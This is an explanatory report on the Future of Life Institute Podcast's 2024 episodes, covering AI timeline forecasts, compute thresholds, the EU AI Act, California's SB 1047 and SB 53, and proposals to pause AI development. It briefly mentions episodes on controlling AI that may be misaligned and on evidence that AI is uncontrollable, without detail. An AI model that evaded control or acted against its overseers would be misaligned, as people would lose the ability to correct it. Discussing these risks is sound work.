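# The Future of Life Institute Podcast in 2024: AI governance, timelines and alignment

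## The podcast, its publisher and the 24 episodes of 2024

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is an interview programme about the risks and prospects of powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a nonprofit founded in 2014 that makes grants, lobbies governments and runs public campaigns. FLI released 24 episodes in 2024, nearly all long conversations between the host, Gus Docker, and a single guest. Eighteen were mainly about AI: when human-level systems might arrive, how governments should restrain them, and whether their developers can control them. The other six covered nuclear war, political leadership, innovation prizes and aid to the poor.

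### The publisher

FLI became widely known in March 2023 through an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 33,000 people signed it, according to Longterm Wiki, but the laboratories did not pause. The letter did bring new people into campaigning. Holly Elmore, a guest on the podcast in February 2024, founded the protest group PauseAI US after the letter, as Elmore recounts in the Future of Life Institute profile *Holly Elmore*.

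In 2024 FLI took public positions on many of the questions that Docker put to guests. It lobbied for the European Union's AI Act and for SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed. It pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons and assembled a coalition to make everyone in the "supply chain" of deepfakes legally liable for them. It also convened a panel of experts to grade six AI companies on safety, and the experts judged every company's plans for controlling human-level AI inadequate. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 in Review* (2024) also describes a speech in Lisbon in which FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, argued for building helpful "Tool AI" instead of AI that matches people in all areas.

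Most of the money behind this work comes from a single gift in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI a large holding of Shiba Inu, a joke currency whose price had soared. InfluenceWatch, a website about advocacy groups, values the donation at $665.8 million in its profile *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. According to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute over $500M SHIB*, FLI eventually sold the tokens for around $500 million, although Buterin had expected them to raise no more than $10–25 million. Part of the proceeds became an endowment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2024*, FLI took in only about $85,000 that year and spent $17.4 million, of which $8.4 million went to grantmaking, $5.3 million to policy work, $2.1 million to education and outreach, and the rest to administration. Spending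 rose to $46.2 million in 2025.

Elon Musk paid for FLI's first grants to AI-safety researchers. FLI now refuses donations from governments and from any company trying to build human-level AI, including Musk's, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. Buterin has no say in FLI's decisions and has since distanced himself from it. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports his warning that big political campaigns over AI could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a global backlash. The podcast does not depend on advertisers, subscribers or the AI industry, and its donors have little influence over it, so any slant in its choice of guests more likely comes from FLI's own convictions.

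### The host and the format

Docker works for FLI as podcast host and director. He studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen and takes part in the Danish effective altruism movement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Gus Docker*. Effective altruists try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and donors from the movement have paid for much of the research on AI risk. Docker is not pessimistic about technology in general. In the Foresight Institute's *Gus Docker*, an interview for another podcast, he was excited about the far future but granted that AI might endanger it.

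Two episodes in 2024 departed from the usual format. In January Nathan Labenz, who hosts his own programme, *The Cognitive Revolution*, interviewed the entrepreneur Flo Crivello. In May Tegmark joined the conversation with Christian Nunes about deepfakes, a subject FLI was then campaigning on.

The podcast has run since 2015, and Lucas Perry was one of its earlier hosts. Most episodes since then have lasted between 48 minutes and an hour and a half, according to *Future of Life Institute Podcast*, its page on the directory site Play Podcasts. In 2024 a new episode appeared every fifteen days on average. The conversation with Connor Leahy, an AI-company founder, lasted more than an hour and forty minutes, while the one with Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, took about half an hour. FLI's annual report mentions "new audiences worldwide" for the podcast but doesn't give listener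 numbers.

### Terms that recur in the episodes

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people can do. Guests define it differently, so two people who both expect AGI by 2030 may be predicting different things. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The most useful timelines attach probabilities to dates, since "by 2030" could mean near certainty or a 50% chance.

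*Training compute* is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The largest models of 2024 took more than 10^25 of these steps, a one followed by 25 zeros. Forecasters use training compute as a rough gauge of progress. Lawmakers like it because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do.

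*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. A very capable system may still be badly aligned, and most of the podcast's more pessimistic guests fear that combination.

### The episodes

| Date (2024) | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | Carl Robichaud, nuclear-risk specialist at Longview Philanthropy | Preventing nuclear war |
| 19 January | Flo Crivello, founder of the AI start-up Lindy | AI as a new form of life; regulation |
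| 2 February | Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist, University of Louisville | Evidence that AI is uncontrollable |
| 16 February | Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth group Encode Justice | Social effects of AI |
| 29 February | Holly Elmore, founder of PauseAI US | Pausing AI development; protest |
| 14 March | Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts | A survey of AI researchers |
| 5 April | Annie Jacobsen, journalist | How a nuclear war could unfold, second by second |
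| 19 April | Liron Shapira, entrepreneur and commentator on AI risk | The goals of a superintelligence |
| 3 May | Dan Faggella, founder of the AI market-research firm Emerj | The race to AGI |
| 24 May | Christian Nunes, president of the National Organization for Women | Deepfakes |
| 7 June | Christian Ruhl, researcher at the charity Founders Pledge | US–China war, hotlines, pandemics |
| 21 June | Anton Korinek, economist, University of Virginia | Automation, wages and explosive growth |
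| 11 July | Emilia Javorsky, director of FLI's Futures programme | How AI concentrates power |
| 25 July | Mary Robinson, chair of The Elders | Long-view leadership |
| 9 August | Anousheh Ansari, head of the XPRIZE Foundation | Innovation prizes |
| 22 August | Samuel Hammond, economist at the Foundation for American Innovation | Accelerating AI and how governments should respond |
| 12 September | Tom Barnes, researcher at Founders Pledge | Building a resilient world |
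| 27 September | Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI-safety group Redwood Research | Controlling AI that may be misaligned; timelines |
| 11 October | Tamay Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch AI | AI in 2030 |
| 25 October | Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group Control AI | "A Narrow Path", a plan for safe AI |
| 8 November | Suzy Shepherd, filmmaker | *Writing Doom*, a short film on superintelligence |
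| 22 November | Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture | Why AGI could cause human extinction |
| 5 December | Nathan Labenz, host of *The Cognitive Revolution* | AI progress since GPT-4 |
| 19 December | Nick Allardice, head of the charity GiveDirectly | AI for cash transfers and disaster prediction |

Judging by their titles, none of the 2024 episodes is about the EU AI Act or SB 1047, which is surprising because FLI counted its work on both among the highlights of its year. Legislation did come up in broader conversations. The timestamps on the page for the Crivello interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Special* (2024), show a little under three minutes on President Biden's executive order on AI. Guests who spoke at length about restraining AI mostly came to present their own proposals, such as Elmore's pause or Miotti's plan, and less often to discuss a bill then before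 a legislature.

### The written record

FLI publishes each episode as video and audio, with show notes consisting of a short summary and timestamps. The 2024 episode pages have no transcripts, but podcast apps such as Metacast offer their own.

The show notes are good evidence of which topics came up and for how long, but not of what anyone thought about them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting* (2024), the heading "What about China?" covers ten minutes, but the notes don't give Elmore's answer. Eight minutes of the Yampolskiy interview come under the heading "Evidence for AI being uncontrollable", and the notes don't describe the evidence. Occasionally a summary includes a claim, as when FLI notes that Crivello expects AGI in two to eight years, but it leaves out his reasoning and his definition of AGI. Many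 of the guests had already set out their case in writing, however, and those texts are a better guide to their arguments than the notes are. Leahy came to discuss *The Compendium*, a long online document about extinction risk, and Miotti's plan is also a published text.

### Who came on, and who did not

Half of the 18 guests who discussed AI warn the public about it or campaign to restrain it: Yampolskiy, Revanur, Elmore, Shapira, Nunes, Javorsky, Miotti, Shepherd and Leahy. Their concerns ranged from deepfakes that already harm women (Nunes) to human extinction (Leahy). The other half were researchers, mostly from small nonprofits, and a few people from business. Only Yampolskiy and Korinek held university posts.

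Seven of the 24 guests also had clear ties to FLI, most of which can be traced through its annual report. Javorsky is on FLI's staff. FLI gave $250,000 to Encode, Revanur's organisation, and $109,564 to the University of Virginia for Korinek's research. The Elders, the group of former leaders that Robinson chaired, received $294,160 and published a joint open letter with FLI. Shepherd's film had won the $20,000 grand prize in an FLI contest that closed in August, about ten weeks before the interview. Nunes's and Miotti's organisations were partners in the deepfakes campaign, as was Encode. Ruhl and Barnes had a weaker tie through their employer, Founders Pledge, which InfluenceWatch lists among FLI's past funders.

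There is no sign that FLI paid anyone to appear, and some of the grants may have come after the interviews, since the annual report lists them only by year. Such overlaps are also hard to avoid in a small field. Still, some of these episodes also publicized FLI's own projects. The notes for the Nunes episode link to the amendments FLI wanted in deepfake legislation, and those for Javorsky's include an invitation to apply for an FLI grant.

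No guest on the 24 episodes worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI, the six companies that FLI's panel graded that December. FLI has no standing rule against such guests, since its index of older episodes includes one with Daniela and Dario Amodei about Anthropic, which they helped found. Perhaps it invited company staff in 2024 and they declined. The guests also included no serving legislator or regulator, nobody from a Chinese institution, and no prominent scientist who thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced, such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

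Docker's interviews were not entirely one-sided. The headings for Elmore's episode include the risks of a pause and the idea that chips would accumulate during one, making the eventual leap in AI more sudden. Robichaud's include "Have we overestimated nuclear risk?" Crivello discussed whether regulation would end up benefiting the large companies it is meant to restrain, a common complaint about proposals like FLI's. But listeners mostly heard such objections in interviews with guests who already took the danger seriously, and even someone who heard all 24 episodes would have had little idea how common that view is among people who build AI. Katja Grace's episode in March came closest to answering this, because it covered a survey of AI researchers in general, the largest conducted up to that time.

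## Forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive

### Asking AI researchers

Katja Grace helped run surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. She and Docker discussed them for the first eighteen minutes of the March episode, going by the timestamps in Future of Life Institute's *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers* (2024). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (journal version, October 2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report writing to people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They offered payment, and 2,778 people took part, 15% of those contacted. To keep the questionnaire short, they gave each person a random selection of the questions.

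About 1,700 respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each gave three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of this. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

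A smaller group of 774 estimated when every *occupation* would be automatable, again meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply. On average, they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% date is 69 years later than the one for tasks, although the two should be close, since occupations consist of tasks and machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every job. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which probably led them to give a later date for all occupations.

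A subtler change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and half gave its probability by a given year. On the question about tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. So 2047 is one of several dates the profession gave, depending on how the question was worded.

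The team also asked about the long-run effects of such machines. The median respondent gave "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, a 5% chance. The mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Three more direct questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment produced medians of 5% or 10%, and between 41% and 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. Still, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Despite these concerns, there was little support for a halt. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 39% chose a faster one and 35% a slower one, including only 5% who chose "much slower".

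The response rate was 15%, so the results would be misleading if people who worry about AI were more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues reply that their invitation gave few clues about the subject and that most groups they could compare responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and 10.3% about its social effects. Respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, but there were so few of them that they can't have produced the main results. A smaller bias is still possible.

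The team largely concedes the objection that is harder to answer, which is that experts in a subject often forecast it badly. In a separate study from 2022, "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. Grace and colleagues answer that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. This works when the errors cancel out. But if a change of wording shifts the whole group's forecasts by decades, the respondents share an error that a larger sample won't remove.

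### Extrapolating computing power

Tamay Besiroglu discussed a forecast that depends less directly on opinion on the podcast in October. The show notes, Future of Life Institute's *Tamay Besiroglu on AI in 2030* (2024), link to *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a report that his research group, Epoch AI, had published seven weeks earlier. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch attributed much of AI's improvement to that growth. The report examines whether physical limits would stop the growth in compute before 2030.

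| Limit | What Epoch expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power, sites across the US | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments or their equivalent) | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
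| Latency | Delays that no amount of extra hardware removes | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip drew up to 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in all. If the trend continued, a training run in 2030 would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that gain, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts. US data centres used a little over 20 gigawatts in total on average at the time.

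Chips looked less restrictive, because a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents and Epoch's central estimate was that 100 million could be available for training. The bottlenecks were memory supply and the packaging that joins processors to memory. Ordinary silicon production was not a bottleneck.

The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web held about 500 trillion, some 30 times as many. Developers get the best results by enlarging the model and its data in proportion, so 30 times the data goes with a model 30 times the size and about 900 times the compute. That comes to 8×10^28 FLOP, which is below the trend for 2030. Developers would have to make up the difference with images, video, audio or AI-generated text.

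Latency sets a limit because some calculations in training have to wait for the results of others. A developer can process more data at each step, but beyond a certain point the model learns little from the extra data. Epoch AI put this limit far above the trend. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a separate Epoch AI analysis, estimates that delays in moving data begin to impede training at 2×10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the 2030 figure, unless developers find ways to process much more data at each step.

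Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, so this would be a 10,000-fold increase, roughly the same as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the increase takes 6.6 years from GPT-4's release in March 2023, which gives late 2029. If it grows threefold a year, the increase takes 8.4 years, which gives 2031. The date also depends on whether companies are willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, which Epoch did not try to predict.

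None of this gives a date for AGI, and Besiroglu's own date was much later than 2030. By April 2025 he had left Epoch and, with his colleague Ege Erdil, founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked when AI would be able to replace any remote worker, Erdil said about 2045. Besiroglu expected this slightly sooner, by "five years or by 20%", which put his date around 2040.

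He reasoned that training compute had grown by nine or ten factors of ten in about a decade, and that a major new ability had come with roughly every three of them: complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning and code. He thought several major abilities were still missing, such as staying coherent over long projects and acting independently. But he saw room for only three or four more factors of ten before data centres and power plants took a sizeable share of world output. At the earlier rate, that is enough for one more major ability.

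Patel objected that turning a raw language model into a useful chatbot had taken only about 1% more compute, and teaching models to reason seemed to have taken little more, so perhaps getting them to act independently would also take little. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight and would have looked insurmountable in 2015, without large language models to build on. Erdil added that people underestimate how much jobs involve. A travel agent does much more than book flights, and Anthropic's Claude could probably tell a player how to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game but had itself been stuck there for 48 hours. His point may also explain some of the gap in Grace's survey, since people who think about whole jobs notice requirements that a list of tasks leaves out. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could finish an unfamiliar, newly released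 video game, or if OpenAI's revenue reached about $500 billion.

His former colleagues at Epoch AI also forecast computing power without giving a date for AGI. Their report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects models trained with 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of writing. Extrapolation works for tasks at which AI is already improving, but some tasks showed no such improvement. Epoch's example was proving a substantive new mathematical theorem without help.

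### Judging the pace of progress

In August 2024, seventeen months after GPT-4's release, Docker's interview with Samuel Hammond began with the question of whether AI was "plateauing or accelerating". Hammond's answer is in the title, Future of Life Institute's *Samuel Hammond on why AI Progress is Accelerating* (2024). In December, Nathan Labenz surveyed developments since GPT-4 in Future of Life Institute's *Nathan Labenz on the State of AI and Progress since GPT-4* (2024), whose headings include cheaper models, agents, robotics and "Money is not the limiting factor in AI".

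Labenz and Besiroglu both discussed inference-time compute, the computation a model does while working on an answer. It complicates the question of whether AI was slowing down, because developers who gain less from making models larger can still improve them by letting them work for longer. Training compute alone may therefore understate progress. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for success, made inference-time compute far more effective and brought breakthroughs on several benchmarks.

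According to the timestamps in Future of Life Institute's *Ryan Greenblatt on AI Control, Timelines, and Slowing Down Around Human-Level AI* (2024), Greenblatt's September interview included half an hour on timelines and on *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The timestamps don't include dates for AGI, but he gave some in the summer of 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*. His median forecasts were around 2030 or 2031 for AI that fully automates AI research, and around 2033 for AI that beats all humans at any job, even one it has to learn as it goes. Once the first happens, he expects the second "probably within a year". His medians are further apart than that because the second step takes much longer in some possible futures.

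Greenblatt expects a fast takeoff because AI research is unusually easy for AI models to practise. A company can have a model train a tiny model on eight chips, score the result automatically and repeat this many times. Partial success is visible, which is often not true in mathematics, and separate improvements usually add up. Systems as good as the best human researchers would build better systems, which would speed up the research again. His median guess is that this would fit four or five years of progress into one. Roughly five years separate GPT-3 from Anthropic's Mythos.

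Patel doubted that research could speed up so much without more hardware. Greenblatt himself put Mythos's training compute at a little over a thousand times GPT-3's, and better methods would have to make up for all of that. Patel said that many researchers were trying to make models reason in 2022 but succeeded only once far more compute was available. Greenblatt answered that they would have gone faster if they could have run each experiment immediately and without bugs, and that abundant compute had partly made up for badly tuned experiments. They disagreed about how far research labour can replace hardware, and neither had a direct measurement of it.

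The researchers in Grace's survey were more cautious. Their median estimates were a 50% chance that the general argument for such a feedback loop was right, but only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of matching them at every task.

### The record to December 2026

Events have already tested some of these forecasts. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. They expected the mathematics in the 2040s at the earliest, but AI was settling open conjectures by the summer of 2026. Extrapolation would have missed this too, because Epoch had chosen the same ability as its example of a task without visible progress. The respondents did better on a nearer milestone. They gave even odds that AI would be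 able to fine-tune a language model (adapt it with further training) by 2028. In the 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt judged that AI already matched mediocre human researchers in machine learning, for whom fine-tuning is routine work.

Epoch's forecast for chips has been accurate so far. In its 2024 report, Epoch expected shipments of 1.5 to 2 million H100s that year. Broadcom alone, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slightly faster than the 2.3-fold growth in installed capacity that *AI in 2030* projected.

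Individual training runs may have fallen behind the trend of fourfold growth in compute each year. GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 FLOP, so Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos implies a few times 10^26, or perhaps twenty times as much as GPT-4. Three years of growth on trend would have produced a sixty-fourfold increase. Greenblatt was guessing in conversation, and another company may have trained a larger model. If his figure is about right, training runs would not reach 2×10^29 FLOP until around the end of 2030, even if fourfold growth resumed. The figure would also count against Besiroglu's rule of thumb, since AI learned to prove new theorems and do passable research with little more than one extra factor of ten in compute.

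Hammond was right that AI was not levelling off. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, such a figure had less than a 4% chance. METR's estimate covers one company and rests partly on judgement, but even its lower end would be hard to reconcile with a plateau.

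The larger forecasts remain open:

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents to Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| The same survey | 2023 | Every occupation automatable | 2116 |
| Erdil | 2025 | AI can do all remote work | About 2045 |
| Besiroglu | 2025 | AI can do all remote work | About 2040 |
| Greenblatt | 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 2030 or 2031 |
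| Greenblatt | 2026 | AI beats all humans on the job | About 2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 2026 | AI researchers that make the best human ones unnecessary | 2027 |

The forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones, and automating AI research demands less than automating every job. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, a capability close to what Erdil expects in 2045. Lifland and colleagues reached their dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work gives mid-2028. The forecasters' full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Several of the methods draw on Anthropic's own data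 or on METR's estimate of its progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues warn that staff may exaggerate the speed-up, and that their own work was published in haste and may contain modelling errors.

The group's dates have also moved both later and earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that by the time the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that in early 2026 he moved his date for an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and three months later METR's estimate led to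 the large revision. Dates that change this much within a year mostly reflect the latest evidence, and another surprising measurement could change them again.

That surprise could also be a slowdown. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that growth in training compute will fall to a third or a quarter of its present pace after 2027–2029, just as natural text runs out. Scaling that took about six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25. If AI has not reached the crucial abilities before the slowdown, they could take decades more to arrive, which is close to Besiroglu's position. The lack of new hardware will matter less if AI can already do most AI research by then.

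The AI Futures Project's forecast will be the first of these to face a clear test, at the end of 2027. The result may still be ambiguous, because the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and the project is calling for a slowdown. If the forecast proves correct, that would not refute Grace's survey, whose respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by that year.

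## Laws, pauses and international limits on AI development

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers in 2024 had to decide which AI models needed oversight before they knew whose forecast was right. They used a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which extra rules apply. The first to take effect was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Docker and Hammond discussed thresholds for five minutes in their August 2024 episode, according to the Future of Life Institute's timestamps. Within days of the episode, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill based on a compute threshold.

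The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. The developer of a model between the two compute thresholds, such as GPT-4 at about 2×10^25 FLOP, would have had to meet the EU's strictest rules but none of SB 1047's, however much the training cost.

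| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53, its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in training cost | 10^26 FLOP; the main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties above it | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, report incidents; the state could sue over severe harm | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
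| A model of 5×10^25 FLOP | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Fate | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in | Governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | In force since January 2026 |

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for thresholds because training compute correlates with a model's abilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without a threshold the rules would burden start-ups and entrench the largest companies.

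Hammond's essay *Ninety-five theses on AI*, which he and Docker often referred to, calls thresholds "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets", though only as a temporary measure. A company that can spend $100 million on a training run can easily afford safety tests and disclosures, so he does not think requiring them would shut out competitors. He prefers thresholds to rules based on how people use AI, which he thinks often reach much further, as in the EU. But he warns against comprehensive laws while the technology is changing fast, and wants American states to avoid "an incompatible patchwork of AI safety regulations". Supporting thresholds therefore did not mean supporting SB 1047, and Biden's order, which he defends, fits his views better.

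Critics doubt that compute will remain a good guide to ability. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that developers pay for compute, so they have an incentive to get the same results with less of it even without regulation. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asks whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute, and concludes that thresholds as then designed would probably fail to reduce risk. Thresholds based on training compute also leave out inference-time compute.

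Events since 2024 partly support the critics, because AI has improved much faster than training compute has grown. But the strongest models still exceed the compute thresholds. Anthropic's Mythos is well above both if Greenblatt's rough estimate of its training compute is right. Regulators can still use the thresholds to decide which leading developers to inspect, but they will miss models that later reach the same abilities with compute below the thresholds.

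### The EU AI Act

Docker's main conversation about the Act was with Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, in November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating it. In Future of Life Institute's *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit*, he explained that the original draft sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as government "social scoring" of citizens and subliminal manipulation. It allowed others, such as screening job applicants or running critical infrastructure, if the developer could document the data behind the system and the steps taken against bias and other risks. Most everyday AI, such as navigation in Google Maps, would be almost entirely exempt.

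This scheme worked badly for general-purpose models. Brakel gave the example of a hospital that builds a chatbot for patients on top of GPT-4. Under the early draft, the hospital would have been liable for everything the chatbot produced, even though it might not understand the model it had bought. FLI lobbied to shift responsibility to the model's developer. The final Act gives developers duties of their own, and the strictest apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

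Brakel still saw gaps in the Act. It required outside audits for very few systems, and it covered only products sold in Europe, so a Slovak company could ignore it when exporting to Uganda. Docker asked why he worried more about too little regulation than too much. Brakel answered that legislators find it very hard to reopen a law and add something big that they missed. If they are too strict, society loses some benefits, perhaps for a couple of decades, and he thought that loss acceptable if extinction was a serious risk. Docker replied that rules often stay in force after they stop being useful.

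The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most rules on high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but legislators quickly reopened the law to give companies more time. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these rules to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

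### SB 1047 and its successor

Sneha Revanur's group, Encode, co-sponsored SB 1047. In California, co-sponsoring a bill entitles an organisation to join the negotiations over its text. Revanur appeared on the podcast in February 2024, the month State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill. The Future of Life Institute's show notes for her episode list segments on elections, social media and whether AIs should identify themselves as AIs, but none on SB 1047. The notes for the episodes with Hammond, Elmore, Greenblatt, Barnes and Miotti mention neither SB 1047 nor the AI Act, although all five guests discussed policy. Elmore and Miotti drew mostly on nuclear treaties to explain how limits on AI might work.

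Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. After the veto he convened a group of experts, whose report recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Revanur told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that those recommendations became the core of SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

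SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047. Its backers had to give up compulsory outside audits, and Revanur conceded that many companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. She also accepted that SB 53 was easier to pass because the release of reasoning models had made legislators more anxious. But she argued that the campaign for SB 1047 helped make SB 53 possible by bringing together trade unions and Hollywood actors and leading the governor to convene his experts. She has an interest in that account, but the order of events supports it. SB 53 also kept the 10^26 threshold, despite the governor's complaint about judging models by size. Dropping the audits and the state's power to sue over severe harm probably did more to make the bill acceptable.

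New York has since passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Encode and its allies have so far defeated attempts in Congress to override such state laws. Revanur values these laws more for the regulators that states are now building up than for the safety plans. Those regulators could act quickly if the federal government does not.

### Elmore's pause and the hardware overhang

Holly Elmore argued in February 2024 for stopping AI development, which testing and disclosure rules allow to continue. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) transcript, PauseAI wants an indefinite global pause on models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, whereas FLI's 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause. Developers would have to show that their systems were safe before resuming. Elmore was willing to wait a century, and thought humanity might decide never to build superintelligence.

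She preferred a treaty like the one against the spread of nuclear weapons, with limits on computing power as the usual means. Few companies make advanced chips, so governments could monitor the supply. She expected enforcement to be harder than for nuclear weapons. She thought it might require an international agency and, as algorithms improved, monitoring of software too.

Docker raised what he called the most common objection, that a pause would create an *overhang*. The objection assumes that chips, training data and algorithms would keep improving while nobody trained larger models. Elmore thought this unlikely, since data centres buy most of the advanced chips and manufacturers would not stockpile chips that nobody wanted. She also expected engineers to take other jobs and AI companies to lose funding. Docker answered that games and cryptocurrency also need chips, and that better algorithms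 are useful everywhere. Elmore expected slower progress on chips, but said she was no expert on algorithms and left his point about them unanswered.

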